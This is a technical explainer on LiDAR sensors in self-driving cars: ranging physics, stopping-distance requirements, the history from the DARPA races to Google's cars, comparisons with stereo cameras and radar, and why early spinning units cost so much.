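# LiDAR in self-driving cars: safety, cost and the move to chip-based sensors

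## What does a LiDAR measure, and what does it mean for a car to depend on it?

LiDAR, short for "light detection and ranging", is a sensor that measures distance in many directions by sending out laser light and detecting what returns. For most of its history it was a military and scientific instrument. Hughes Aircraft built the first one in 1961, soon after the invention of the laser. On a self-driving car, LiDAR detects nearby vehicles, people and objects, and helps the car work out its own position by matching the shapes around it against a stored map. Most companies that develop driverless cars use it for both purposes. Early automotive units cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Manufacturers have since moved much of the sensor onto semiconductor chips, and the price has fallen to a few hundred dollars or less. Judging how that change affected safety requires knowing what the sensor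 measures and how far ahead of a moving car it has to measure.

### From an echo to a distance

Most automotive LiDARs measure time of flight. The unit fires a laser pulse that lasts a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), a detector registers the light that bounces back, and a timing circuit measures the delay. The light covers the distance twice, out and back, so

r = ct/2

where r is the distance to the object, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km per second) and t is the delay. Light that reaches an object 250 m away and returns has travelled 500 m, which takes about 1.67 microseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 cm.

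The hard part of the measurement is timing the echo. The HDL-64E, a spinning unit from the American manufacturer Velodyne, has a listed accuracy of 2 cm and a pulse length of 10 nanoseconds, according to *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies* (2020). Two centimetres of distance corresponds to 0.13 nanoseconds of round-trip travel time, so the electronics have to time the echo to within a small fraction of the pulse's length.

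The reading also depends on the object's reflectivity, the share of incoming light that its surface sends back. *Performance Bounds of Ranging Precision in SPAD-Based dToF LiDAR* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) models a detector that responds to single photons (a SPAD). After each detection, a SPAD can't detect anything for a short "dead time". A strong echo tends to trigger it on the leading edge of the pulse, and it then misses the rest, so a bright object can register as slightly nearer than a dark one at the same distance. Designers can correct for this in several ways.

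Some units, called FMCW LiDAR, send a continuous beam of changing frequency instead of pulses and measure both distance and speed from the returning light.

### Points, and the gaps between them

Each LiDAR measurement gives the distance in one direction. The sensor repeats the measurement across its field of view, the range of horizontal and vertical angles it covers, to produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud. The frame rate is the number of complete scans per second. Each vertical measuring position is called a channel, or line, and the angle between neighbouring measurements is the angular resolution.

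Improving one of these figures can worsen another. The HDL-64E has 64 channels, a field of view of 360° by 26.8°, a frame rate of 5 to 15 scans per second and an output of 1.3 million points per second. At 5 scans per second, each channel gets about 4,060 points per scan, or one every 0.09°, which is close to the 0.08° on the specification sheet. At 15 scans per second, the gap between points is three times as wide. A faster scan is still useful because the car moves between scans. *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) gives 20 scans per second as typical for a car. At that rate, a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 1.7 m between scans.

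Multiplying an angle in radians by the distance gives the physical gap at that distance. At 250 m, an angular resolution of 0.05° (0.00087 radians) gives a gap of about 22 cm.

When the points are 22 cm apart in both directions, the scan can miss a car tyre lying flat on the road. The tyre is roughly 20 cm high and 65 cm across, so one line of the scan may cross it and leave three points, or two lines may pass just above and below it and leave none. There would be about six points on a small child 1 m tall and 30 cm wide, which is enough to establish that something is standing there but hardly enough to tell from its shape what it is. At 100 m the gap between points shrinks to 9 cm, and there would be nearly forty on the same child.

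Coarser sensors do much worse. The HDL-64E has a vertical resolution of 0.4°, so its lines are 70 cm apart at 100 m and the tyre could easily lie between two of them. Velodyne's cheaper VLP-16 has 16 channels spaced 2° apart. *Automatic LiDAR Extrinsic Calibration System using Photodetector and Planar Board* (2020) gives the gap between lines as 87 mm on a target 2.5 m away. At 50 m the gap is 1.75 m, so a child can stand between two lines without returning any points.

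The speed of light limits how many measurements one laser and detector can take. If they wait for each echo from 250 m, they can complete at most 600,000 measurements per second. A forward-facing field of view of 120° by 25°, at a resolution of 0.05° horizontally and vertically, contains 1.2 million directions, so scanning it ten times per second would take 12 million measurements. At least twenty laser-detector pairs would have to work in parallel. Fine resolution at long range therefore takes many lasers and detectors, and the price depends heavily on whether a factory can make them as arrays on a chip, using small surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs) and SPAD detectors.

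### How far ahead the car has to measure

The range a car needs follows from the distance it takes to stop. That distance has two parts, the stretch the car covers before the brakes act and the stretch it covers while braking:

stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2μg)

Here v is the speed, t is now the reaction time, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². At 120 km/h, v is 33.3 m/s. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) lists μ as 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.4 to 0.5 for wet asphalt and 0.2 to 0.3 for packed snow. The table below uses the lowest value in each range. Friction on wet asphalt can be even lower, and *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses 0.25 in a worked example. The calculation assumes a straight, level road, a stationary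 obstacle and full braking.

| Road surface, at 120 km/h | Friction | Braking distance | Total with 0.5 s reaction | Total with 1.5 s reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 81 m | 98 m | 131 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.4 | 142 m | 158 m | 192 m |
| Very slippery wet asphalt | 0.25 | 227 m | 243 m | 277 m |
| Packed snow | 0.2 | 283 m | 300 m | 333 m |

The Queensland Government's *Stopping distances* assumes the longer reaction time for an average driver in an emergency. The half-second for a computer is an assumption, and regulators seem to have had something similar in mind. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without driver input, requires a forward detection range of at least 130 m at 120 km/h, assuming that the car brakes at 5 m/s². Braking at that rate takes 111 m, which leaves 19 m, or 0.57 seconds at 120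 km/h, for the car to react.

At 110 km/h, the formula above gives a stopping distance of 114 m on a dry road and 165 m on a wet one. Queensland Government's *Stopping distances on wet and dry roads* gives 113 m and 143 m, so only the dry figures match closely. The wet figures differ because Queensland assumes a friction coefficient of 0.7 on a wet road, which looks high compared with the other two sources.

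A car at 120 km/h on an ordinary wet motorway has to recognise an obstacle between 160 and 190 m ahead. A LiDAR that reaches 250 m leaves 58 m to spare in the longer case, or 1.7 seconds of driving. The car can use that time, because its software may need several scans before it commits to an emergency stop. In the UN regulation, "detection range" means the distance at which the system reliably recognises a target, after allowing for the sensor's ageing, so the first faint echo comes earlier. On snow even 250 m is too little, and the only remedy is to drive more slowly, which the regulation also requires.

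### Why eye safety limits the range

Getting a usable echo from 250 m is hard because so little light comes back. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give the received power as

P = E · (cηA / 2r²) · β · T

where E is the energy of the pulse, η the efficiency of the system, A the area of the receiving lens, β a term for the target's reflectivity and T the fraction of light that survives the trip through the air. The r² does the damage. An object at 250 m returns one twenty-fifth of the light that it would return at 50 m.

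Dark objects are harder to detect, so the industry commonly quotes range for a target that reflects 10% of the light. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (Guo, 2025) models range in full sunlight, where stray daylight makes the echo harder to pick out. In Guo's model, maximum range grows only with the fourth root of reflectivity, because a brighter object also reflects more sunlight, so an object that reflects 80% of the light is detectable 1.7 times as far away as one that reflects 10%. Range grows with the square root of the laser's peak power, so doubling the range takes four times the power. Guo defines maximum range as the distance at which the sensor detects half of the pulses, and points out that manufacturers each measure range in their own way. A range of "250 m" on a data sheet therefore means little unless one also knows how dark the target was, how bright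 the day was and how often the sensor missed.

Eye safety limits how powerful the laser can be. Automotive LiDARs have to meet class 1 of the international laser standard IEC 60825-1, which counts as safe for people who look into the beam. *Requirements for Automotive LiDAR Systems* lists what determines the permitted output: wavelength, pulse duration, frame rate, the number of pulses per frame and the spread of the beam. A designer can raise the peak power by shortening the pulse, but a shorter pulse needs faster electronics, which let in more noise.

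Wavelength makes the largest difference to how much power the eye-safety standard allows, and the industry has settled on two wavelengths. Most units use 905 nanometres, just beyond visible red. The eye focuses light between 400 and 1,400 nanometres onto the retina, and *Nanosecond multipulse retinal damage thresholds of elongated irradiance profiles* describes how this can concentrate a beam on a very small area of tissue. Other units use 1,550 nanometres. *SPADs and SiPMs Arrays for Long-Range High-Speed Light Detection and Ranging (LiDAR)* explains that the front of the eye absorbs light of this wavelength before it reaches the retina. The standard therefore allows these units more power.

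Ordinary silicon detectors do not respond to 1,550 nanometres, so a unit that uses this wavelength for its extra power needs indium gallium arsenide detectors, which cost more. Water also absorbs the longer wavelength more strongly, a drawback in rain and fog. *Advances in LiDAR Hardware Technology* puts the usual maximum range of 905-nanometre units at 200 m for a 10% target. That would exceed the 192 m of the wet-road case by only 8 m. By Guo's square-root rule, increasing the range from 200 m to 250 m takes 56% more peak power, or an equivalent gain from better optics and detectors.

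### What cameras and radar measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light arriving from each direction. It is the best of the three sensors for recognising things, such as a brake light or a road sign, but software has to estimate distance from the image. Li and Ibanez-Guzman, who work at Renault, describe LiDAR as strong at measuring distance but weak at recognition, and recommend combining it with a camera.

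Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and relative speed directly. *You Shall Not Pass* (2025) gives typical ranges of 5 to 200 m for car radar, up to 200 m for LiDAR and up to 250 m for cameras. Their reach is similar, but LiDAR resolves finer detail than radar and can pick out a single tyre if its beam hits it. Car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, more than four thousand times that of a 905-nanometre laser, and longer waves spread more. A radar beam from an antenna 10 cm wide spreads by about 2°, so at 250 m it is some 10 m across, wider than two motorway lanes.

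### Spinning, semi-solid-state and solid-state units

LiDARs differ in how they cover the field of view. In a spinning LiDAR, the lasers and detectors rotate together to scan all around the vehicle. In a semi-solid-state LiDAR, they stay fixed and a small moving mirror steers the beam. A solid-state LiDAR, strictly defined, has no moving parts, but Guo also counts units with microscopic moving mirrors as solid-state, and Li and Ibanez-Guzman note that the industry does the same. The strict definition is more useful for questions of safety because moving mirrors of any size can fail mechanically.

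A chip-based LiDAR has its lasers, detectors, processing or beam steering on semiconductor chips. It may still have a moving mirror, though sales material tends to treat "chip-based" and "no moving parts" as the same claim. IEEE Spectrum's *Lidar on a Chip Puts Self-Driving Cars in the Fast Lane*, written by employees of the LiDAR developer Analog Photonics, reports that a handful of rivals were also putting LiDARs on optical chips but still scanned mechanically. Analog Photonics' own product steers its beam with an optical phased array, a row of tiny emitters on the chip. The comparison is partly advertising, but it makes sense only if a LiDAR can be on a chip and still have moving parts.

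### Driver assistance, automated driving and safety-critical sensors

How much a LiDAR failure matters depends on who is driving. In driver assistance, the car steers or brakes while a human remains responsible. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires drivers who use such systems to watch the road at all times. In automated driving, the system performs the whole driving task within stated conditions, such as certain roads or weather, and nobody has to watch the road. RDW's *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority, assigns ultimate responsibility to the driver under assistance and to the manufacturer under full automation. The first global rules for automated driving systems date from June 2026 and require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

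A sensor is safety-critical when its loss or error can cause a crash that nothing else prevents. This depends on the rest of the car, so the same LiDAR can be safety-critical in one vehicle and not in another. If the LiDAR fails in a car with driver assistance, an attentive driver can still brake. However, UNECE warns that drivers supervise a system less closely the better it works, which weakens this protection. A driverless taxi has no driver to step in, so protection has to come from the other sensors and whatever backup the manufacturer has built.

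How much a car depends on its LiDAR can also vary with the obstacle. Cameras, radar and LiDAR will all normally detect a lorry ahead, so the car can lose one of them and still detect it. A black tyre on an unlit road is harder to detect, because the camera may have too little light and rubber returns a poor radar echo. The LiDAR may be the only sensor that detects the tyre, and the three points it collects at 250 m may be the car's only warning.

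A LiDAR can cause a hazard even when nothing has broken. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) separates functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which covers hazards that arise while every part works as designed. Missed and false detections both belong to operational safety. A false detection can make a car brake hard for an obstacle that does not exist, and the vehicle behind may then hit it. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event, even if no component has failed, and the manufacturer must demonstrate this before the car is approved.

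## Why did self-driving developers build their systems around LiDAR?

The dependence on LiDAR goes back to three driverless-vehicle races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007. At least one team entered the first race with cameras alone. In the third, five of the six cars that finished carried the same model of spinning LiDAR. Many engineers from the races then moved to Google, whose first self-driving cars also used it.

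### From the desert to Google

In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off along a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and none completed more than 5% of it. One belonged to a team led by David Hall, the founder of Velodyne, which then made loudspeakers. According to Popular Science's *DARPA Grand Challenge 2004* (2004), the team planned to avoid the difficulty of combining radar and LiDAR data by using video cameras to build a live 3D map of the course. In LIDAR Magazine's *Industry Pioneers*, Hall recalls that stereo vision "was not sufficient to see all the objects all of the time", and that the car needed a sensor that could see all around it, day and night.

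Hall built a LiDAR sensor for the second race, in October 2005. It was a spinning wheel two feet (60 cm) across that carried 64 lasers, according to Vision Systems Design's *Velodyne donates lidar and robotic artifacts to Smithsonian*. The truck dropped out after 26 miles. According to PBS's *Meet the Teams*, the cause was a broken scanner mounting, which cut the power to the navigation system.

Stanford University's car, Stanley, won that race in just under seven hours. Of the 23 vehicles that started, five finished. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes a roof rack with five laser scanners, each tilted down at a slightly different angle. Each scanner measured 181 distances along a line across the road, and the car's movement swept these lines over the ground to build up a point cloud. The lasers could detect obstacles up to about 22 m away, far enough to drive at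 25 mph (40 km/h).

For the 2007 Urban Challenge, DARPA moved the race to a mock town with other traffic. Hall had stopped racing and was selling the sensor, now called the HDL-64E, to other teams. By Velodyne's own count, five of the six cars that finished carried it. The winner was Boss, from Carnegie Mellon University, which relied mainly on lasers and radar. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) explains that the team expected direct measurements of distance and speed to be more useful in this race than richer but harder-to-interpret camera data. It also cites the team's skills as a reason for the choice.

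Google's project was in large part a continuation of these races. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010), its eight cars used many of the same kinds of sensors as Boss. Chris Urmson of the Boss team became the project's technical lead. *How Google's Self-Driving Car Works* (Gianchandani, 2011) quotes him calling the 64-laser Velodyne the "heart of our system". The sensor turned about ten times a second and covered a radius of roughly 70 m, according to MIT Technology Review. A car that reacts in half a second can stop within 70 m from about 100 km/h on dry asphalt, or about 78 km/h on wet asphalt. Google's cars also carried four longer-range radars for fast motorway traffic.

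### Finding obstacles without recognising them

Software that works from a camera image usually has to recognise an object before it can treat it as an obstacle, but a point cloud allows a simpler test. Stanley's software divided the ground ahead into a grid. It marked a square as an obstacle if two nearby points in it differed in height by more than a set threshold, as drivable if it contained points but no such pair, and as unknown if it contained no points. This test works equally well for a rock, a fence post or an object that wasn't in the training data.

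The software initially treated a height difference of more than 15 cm between neighbouring laser points as an obstacle, and it wrongly marked 12.6% of the drivable ground in a test set. The lasers had measured those points at different moments, and the car had pitched or rolled slightly in between. An error of half a degree in the car's estimate of its own tilt shifts a point 30 m away by 26 cm, enough to make a flat road look blocked. The team noticed that the false height differences grew with the time between the two measurements, so it rewrote the test to estimate the probability of a real step given that delay. It tuned the settings on stretches where a human had driven over clear ground. The share of drivable ground marked as obstacles fell to 0.002%.

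The HDL-64E scanned 64 lines at once, which made a more sensitive detection method possible. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008), in *Junior*, describe how Stanford's second car, the runner-up in 2007, used this method to find kerbs. Each laser points down at a fixed angle, so on flat ground it traces a ring around the car as the unit spins. Where something rises from the ground, neighbouring rings are closer together.

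Comparing the gaps between rings is a better way to detect a kerb than comparing heights. Suppose the sensor is 2 m above the road and one beam meets the ground 20 m away. The next beam up, 0.4° higher, would meet flat ground at 21.5 m. If there is a 10 cm kerb at 20.5 m, the second beam hits its face instead. The two points differ in height by less than 10 cm, which the sensor's errors could hide, but the gap between the rings shrinks from 1.5 m to 0.5 m.

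Junior also used geometry to find moving objects. Its software compared two scans taken a moment apart and treated an obstacle in a place that had just been empty as evidence of movement. Montemerlo and colleagues knew of no case in the race where Junior hit an obstacle or ran over a kerb. But the course was easy, with speeds generally limited to 30 mph (48 km/h) and no pedestrians or cyclists.

Recognition still matters for predicting what an obstacle will do. *Towards Fully Autonomous Driving* (Levinson, Askeland and colleagues, 2011) describes a later version of Junior that separated objects by depth, then classified them as cars, cyclists or pedestrians. The classification was about 98% accurate when the separation had worked. When a pedestrian pressed the button at a crossing, however, the software merged the person with the pole. The car still had an obstacle on its map, but no warning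 that a person there might step into the road.

### Locating the car on a stored map

A car about 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 80 cm to spare on each side. Urmson said in 2011 that satellite positioning alone could be wrong by several metres. Adding motion sensors helps, but *Toward Robotic Cars*, a review of the Stanford vehicles, puts the combined system's typical error at a metre or more, which is enough to place the car in the wrong lane.

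Levinson, Montemerlo and Thrun (2007), in *Map-Based Precision Vehicle Localization in Urban Environments*, showed how LiDAR could close the gap. The method has three steps:

1. Someone drives the route in advance while the LiDAR records how strongly each patch of road reflects its infrared light. Painted lane markings stand out from the asphalt.
2. Software assembles the readings into an overhead picture of the road surface.
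3. When the car later drives itself, it compares its live scan with the picture and works out which position fits best.

The estimate of the car's position was accurate to around 10 cm, more than ten times better than conventional methods based on satellite positioning. The 2011 version also stored how much each patch's brightness varied, so the software could give more weight to the parts of the map most likely to stay the same. This version kept the sideways error below 10 cm and had no catastrophic failure in hundreds of miles of testing.

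Google's engineers drove each route one or more times before a test. eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles* adds that they logged lane markers and traffic signs along the way. A stored map also makes obstacles easier to interpret. An object that looks like a post is probably a post if it was there last week, but it may be a person if it wasn't.

### Measuring at night

LiDAR supplies its own light, so it works at least as well in darkness as in sunlight. A reflectivity map recorded at noon should still match a scan taken at midnight, whereas photographs of the street at those two times would look quite different. Levinson and colleagues reported that all of Junior's algorithms worked both day and night.

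At night, cameras depend on headlights and street lamps. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) states that camera-only systems struggle to estimate depth in low light, at long distances and when objects are partly hidden. The Stanford and Google cars still needed cameras for one task, reading traffic lights, both day and night.

### Why distance is harder to get from images

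A pair of cameras can measure distance by triangulation. The same object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference, measured in pixels, is the disparity. With z for the distance, f for the focal length in pixels, b for the gap between the cameras (the baseline) and d for the disparity,

z = f·b/d

A distant object has a small disparity, so a small mistake in matching the two images changes the answer a great deal. *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017) derives the size of the error by differentiating this formula:

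error in z = z² × disparity error / (f·b)

Doubling the distance quadruples the error. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives typical values for KITTI, an early public driving dataset: a focal length of 721 pixels and a baseline of 0.54 m. The table uses these values with errors of one pixel and a tenth of a pixel, the latter of which the RealSense paper measured for its own cameras. The table also includes a 2 m baseline, which *Depth Sensing Beyond LiDAR Range* (2020) treats as about the limit because the cameras have to fit on the car.

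| Sensor | Error at 50 m | Error at 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo, 0.54 m baseline, 1 pixel error | 6.4 m | 26 m |
| Stereo, 0.54 m baseline, 0.1 pixel error | 0.64 m | 2.6 m |
| Stereo, 2 m baseline, 0.1 pixel error | 0.17 m | 0.69 m |
| LiDAR (listed accuracy of the HDL-64E) | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |

Yurong You and colleagues give a depth error of 5.8 m for a one-pixel disparity error at 50 m. The table's figure is slightly higher because the formula is an approximation for small errors, and one pixel is not small when the disparity is only about eight pixels.

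The LiDAR error in the table stays constant with distance because a given timing error produces the same distance error at any range, although weaker echoes are harder to time. Even the best stereo arrangement in the table is over thirty times less accurate than LiDAR at 100 m. A longer focal length or a sharper image sensor would narrow the difference, but You et al. point out that the computation needed for stereo depth grows with the cube of the resolution.

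How much this matters depends on the task. An error of 69 cm at 100 m would hardly affect a decision to brake, but an error of 26 m would. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls stereo indispensable for motorway driving, where cars have to detect other vehicles beyond 200 m, because it measures distance without needing any prior information about the object. The paper also says that stereo's accuracy is hardest to maintain at that range.

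Averaging over an object's pixels does not remove the error either. Yurong You and colleagues found that stereo methods detect objects reliably but tend to place the whole object too near or too far. In one example, all the points on a car were off by about 2 m. The researchers added a simple LiDAR with only four beams, too few to show an object's shape but enough to correct its distance. This improved 3D detection by a further 27%.

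### Teaching cameras what distance looks like

A single camera has no second view from which to triangulate distance, but software can learn from examples to estimate it, using clues such as how large cars usually look and where the road meets the horizon. Training the software takes many images in which the true distances are known, and in driving research those distances normally come from LiDAR.

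Stanley did an early version of this during the 2005 race. The team estimated that the car needed to reach 35 mph (56 km/h), and its laser range of 22 m was too short for that speed. So the software took a patch of ground 10 to 20 m ahead that the lasers had found clear, learned its colours, and searched the camera image for the same colours further away. This often extended the view to 70 m, and the software adapted within a second when the car moved from pavement to grass. The team used the camera only to control speed, not to steer, because colour also changes on flat ground. If the camera found no clear path within 40 m, the car slowed to a speed at which the laser range was long enough.

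Modern networks learn from far larger datasets but are still limited by the sensor that recorded their training data. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) tested current depth-estimation models against LiDAR that reaches beyond 400 m. The estimates began to fall short of the true distance at between 75 and 125 m, depending on the model, and every single-camera method they compared underestimated long distances. They attribute this to training data dominated by close-range LiDAR returns. If they are right, better long-range LiDAR data would improve camera-based depth estimates, and part of today's shortfall is not inherent to single-camera vision.

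### The gap on a standard benchmark

Researchers commonly compare 3D detection systems on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. The software has to place a box around each object in ten classes, such as cars and pedestrians. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the software finds more objects with fewer false alarms. A detection counts only if the centre of its box is close enough to the object's true position on the ground (*Compressed Map Priors for 3D Perception*, 2026), so a camera system that spots a pedestrian but badly misjudges the distance gets no credit for it.

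| Detector | Sensors | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| CenterNet (2019, historical) | Cameras | 0.306 |
| CenterPoint (older design) | LiDAR | 0.596 |
| CenterPoint with an untrained camera check (2026) | LiDAR and cameras | 0.630 |
| CenterPoint with learned camera fusion | LiDAR and cameras | 0.670 |

The last three rows come from *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026). The LiDAR detector's mAP was almost twice that of the early camera detector. On the nuScenes detection score, which also counts errors in position, size, direction and speed, the LiDAR detector scored 0.668 and the camera detector 0.328. Neither detector is state of the art, so the 0.29 gap in mAP is historical and probably overstates the present one. The bottom rows also show that cameras can supply information that LiDAR alone misses. Even the untrained check, which lowers the score of any LiDAR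 detection that the cameras do not confirm, provides about half the benefit of learned fusion.

Research from 2026 suggests that cameras are still weak at measuring distance. *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports state-of-the-art camera results on the nuScenes benchmark, but its system used a stored point-cloud map of the area to reduce uncertainty about depth. On the Waymo Open Dataset, another widely used benchmark, *CAM3DNet* (2026) follows the standard practice of scoring camera-only systems with measures that tolerate errors along the line of sight. Comparing those scores directly with ordinary LiDAR scores would overstate how well the cameras perform.

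The usual scores can also be unfair to cameras. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compared camera, LiDAR and combined detectors on nuScenes and found that conventional error measures penalise camera systems much more heavily than a measure designed around safety. The box a detector draws around an object can be somewhat misplaced without making the car's next move dangerous. nuScenes is also of little use for judging performance on motorways, because its LiDAR reaches only about 100 m, well short of the stopping distance at 120 km/h on a wet road.

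### How the choice reinforced itself

Once a company has mapped a city by LiDAR reflectivity, the simplest way to use the map is to put a LiDAR on every car. Existing software also encouraged developers to keep using LiDAR. Stanford's 2011 car still ran a modified version of the low-level code from the 2005 and 2007 races. Even research intended to replace the sensor used its data format. The "pseudo-LiDAR" method, which You et al. improved, converts camera images into a point cloud so that developers can use detectors written for LiDAR without changing them.

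Training datasets were also built around LiDAR. Schwarzkopf and colleagues compare nine large driving datasets, including nuScenes and their own, and all nine include LiDAR. Even researchers building a camera-only system will therefore probably train or test it on distances measured by LiDAR. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, describes a "virtuous cycle" in its *Fact Sheet*, in which better sensors produce better data for the software, and better software helps engineers improve the sensors. This cycle also makes it harder for developers to switch to a different approach.

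Carmakers with less invested in point clouds were divided. In 2015 Mercedes-Benz showed a self-driving concept car that used cameras, radar and ultrasound, while Nissan had already concluded that self-driving cars required laser scanners, according to Mobility Engineering's *Lower-Cost Lidar Is Key to Self-Driving Future*. There were strong technical reasons to measure distance directly, but doing so did not require a 64-laser unit on the roof. With stereo cameras and only four beams, You and colleagues came close to the 64-beam result on some measures. Waymo kept the detailed point cloud but designed its own LiDAR when a single rooftop unit cost more than the car beneath it.

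## Why did spinning LiDAR cost so much, and how did developers respond?

Velodyne's HDL-64E, a rooftop LiDAR unit, sold for about $80,000 around 2015 and could cost more than the car it was mounted on. Wolfgang Juchmann, then Velodyne's director of sales and marketing, told Mobility Engineering that the high price came mainly from the manual labour that went into each scanner, rather than from its parts. Much of that labour was needed because every line of the scan had its own laser.

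### A separate laser for every line

Earlier laser scanners usually had a single laser and a moving mirror that swept the beam along one line, so the whole instrument had to tilt up and down to build a 3D picture. David Hall wanted more points than one laser could supply. His patent *High definition lidar system* (Hall, 2011), filed in 2007, describes 64 pairs of lasers and detectors mounted in a single spinning head. Each pair points at a fixed vertical angle, a third of a degree from its neighbour, and the rotation carries it around the horizon.

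The number of lasers therefore sets the vertical detail and matters less for speed. Each laser in the HDL-64E fires only about 20,000 times a second to produce the sensor's 1.3 million points per second, and no more than two fire at once, according to Velodyne's *HDL-64E S2 and S2.1 High Definition LiDAR Sensor User's Manual*. Halving the spacing between scan lines took twice as many lasers and detectors, and twice the work of aligning them. A long-range scan 25° high with a vertical resolution of 0.05° would take 500 channels.

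The 64 pairs sit in two blocks of 32, one above the other. Each block has 16 lasers behind each of two lenses, and 32 detectors behind a third, larger lens. During assembly, someone has to line up each laser with its own detector and glue it in place. If the lens has a focal length of 10 cm, a laser that sits a tenth of a millimetre out of position sends its beam 10 cm off target at 100 m. The detector then misses part of the returning light unless it is off by the same amount in the same direction.

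A motor also spins the head 5 to 20 times a second, and an encoder records its angle so that the software can work out which way each laser was facing when it fired. A lockout circuit keeps the lasers off until the head is up to speed. Hall ran three conductors (power, signal and ground) through a rotary coupling in the middle of the base to carry power to the lasers and data out. In *High definition LiDAR system*, a follow-up patent for a 32-laser model, Velodyne Acoustics called off-the-shelf mercury couplers "too unreliable and too big". The company also rearranged the parts inside the head so that assemblers would need fewer counterweights to stop it from shaking.

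Timing an echo takes fast analogue-to-digital converters, which were expensive. Hall reduced this cost by firing only one laser or a few at a time, so that the unit could switch the same converters from detector to detector. Firing so few lasers at once also reduced the risk that a bright reflection from a road sign would blind the other detectors. Every laser-detector pair still needed aligning, however, so that cost could not be shared. Velodyne Acoustics acknowledged "a direct relationship" between the number of pairs and the cost of the sensor, and suggested leaving out some pairs for customers who could manage with fewer lines.

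### Calibrating each unit

Even careful assembly left small differences between the lasers, so Velodyne measured these differences at the factory and supplied each HDL-64E with its own calibration file. The file has eleven values for each laser, or 704 in all, though some are the same for many lasers. These values correct the laser's vertical and horizontal angles, the distance it reports and the brightness it records. Velodyne found the distance corrections by taking measurements at 25.04 m, 2.4 m and 1.93 m. The software interpolates between the results for anything nearer than about 25 m.

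Velodyne instead focused on more precise assembly for the HDL-32E, the 32-laser model it launched in 2011. It aligned the lasers to within half an inch (1.3 cm) of their true position at 100 feet (30 m), an angle of about 0.02°, so all units could share the same calibration file.

Even aligned sensors gave unsteady distance readings. For *Temporal Analysis and Automatic Calibration of the Velodyne HDL-32E LiDAR System*, Chan, Lichti and Belton (2013) measured the distance from an HDL-32E to a flat target about 2 m away for two and a half hours. None of the 16 lasers they analysed gave a stable reading. Some readings fluctuated by more than 5 cm, and most lasers took about half an hour to warm up. An error of 5 cm would hardly affect a car's decision to brake for a pedestrian, but it is more than twice the 2 cm accuracy that Velodyne listed for the larger model. They proposed using any round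 pillars in view to recalibrate the sensor automatically during use, as often as once a second. This reduced the error on their test surfaces by up to 78%.

### Prices and volumes

The table combines the prices that Mobility Engineering gave around 2015 with a later price from *Velodyne Just Cut the Price of Its Most Popular Lidar Sensor* (Edelstein, 2018).

| Model | Channels | Price | Price per channel |
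|---|---|---|---|
| HDL-64E, about 2015 | 64 | $80,000 | $1,250 |
| HDL-32E, about 2015 | 32 | $40,000 | $1,250 |
| VLP-16, about 2015 | 16 | $8,000 | $500 |
| VLP-16, January 2018 | 16 | $4,000 | $250 |

The two larger models cost the same per channel, and at that rate a 500-channel unit would have cost $625,000. The VLP-16 was much cheaper per channel, so the number of lasers can't have been the only factor in the price. Velodyne credited the 2018 price cut to streamlined production at its new San Jose factory. These are selling prices, though, and several start-ups were competing with Velodyne by then, so part of the cut may have come out of its profit margin.

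Production was slow for most of this period. Velodyne had sold just over 600 LiDARs by the end of March 2012, according to Chan and colleagues. About three years later the total was about a thousand, and some 60 people worked at the company's headquarters and plant. *Velodyne opens lidar 'megafactory'* (2017) reports a plan to make a million sensors in 2018 at the San Jose factory. In March 2019, Velodyne announced that it had shipped 30,000 sensors since it began, which was 3% of the number it had planned to make in 2018 alone.

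Velodyne valued those 30,000 sensors at $500 million, or about $16,700 each on average. That is four times the price of a VLP-16 at the time, so the expensive models must have brought in much of the revenue. If Velodyne had sold only HDL-64Es at $80,000 and VLP-16s at $8,000, one unit in eight would have been an HDL-64E, and those units would have earned more than half the revenue. The real mix included other models and presumably some discounts, but Velodyne was clearly not a mass-market supplier. Edelstein noted in 2018 that it was still selling mainly to small development projects.

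Juchmann expected LiDAR to get cheaper as car radar had, which cost about $10,000 a unit a decade earlier. Prices would fall if Velodyne could make millions of sensors, but nobody was going to order that many at the existing price.

### What carmakers wanted

According to Juchmann, carmakers wanted to pay $100 to $200. The HDL-64E cost at least four hundred times as much, and even the much coarser VLP-16 cost at least twenty times as much after the 2018 price cut.

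The HDL-64E's shape was also a problem, because carmakers wanted to hide the sensor in the bodywork and it works best on top of the roof. It is a cylinder 25 cm tall and 20 cm across, weighs about 13 kg and draws nearly 50 watts.

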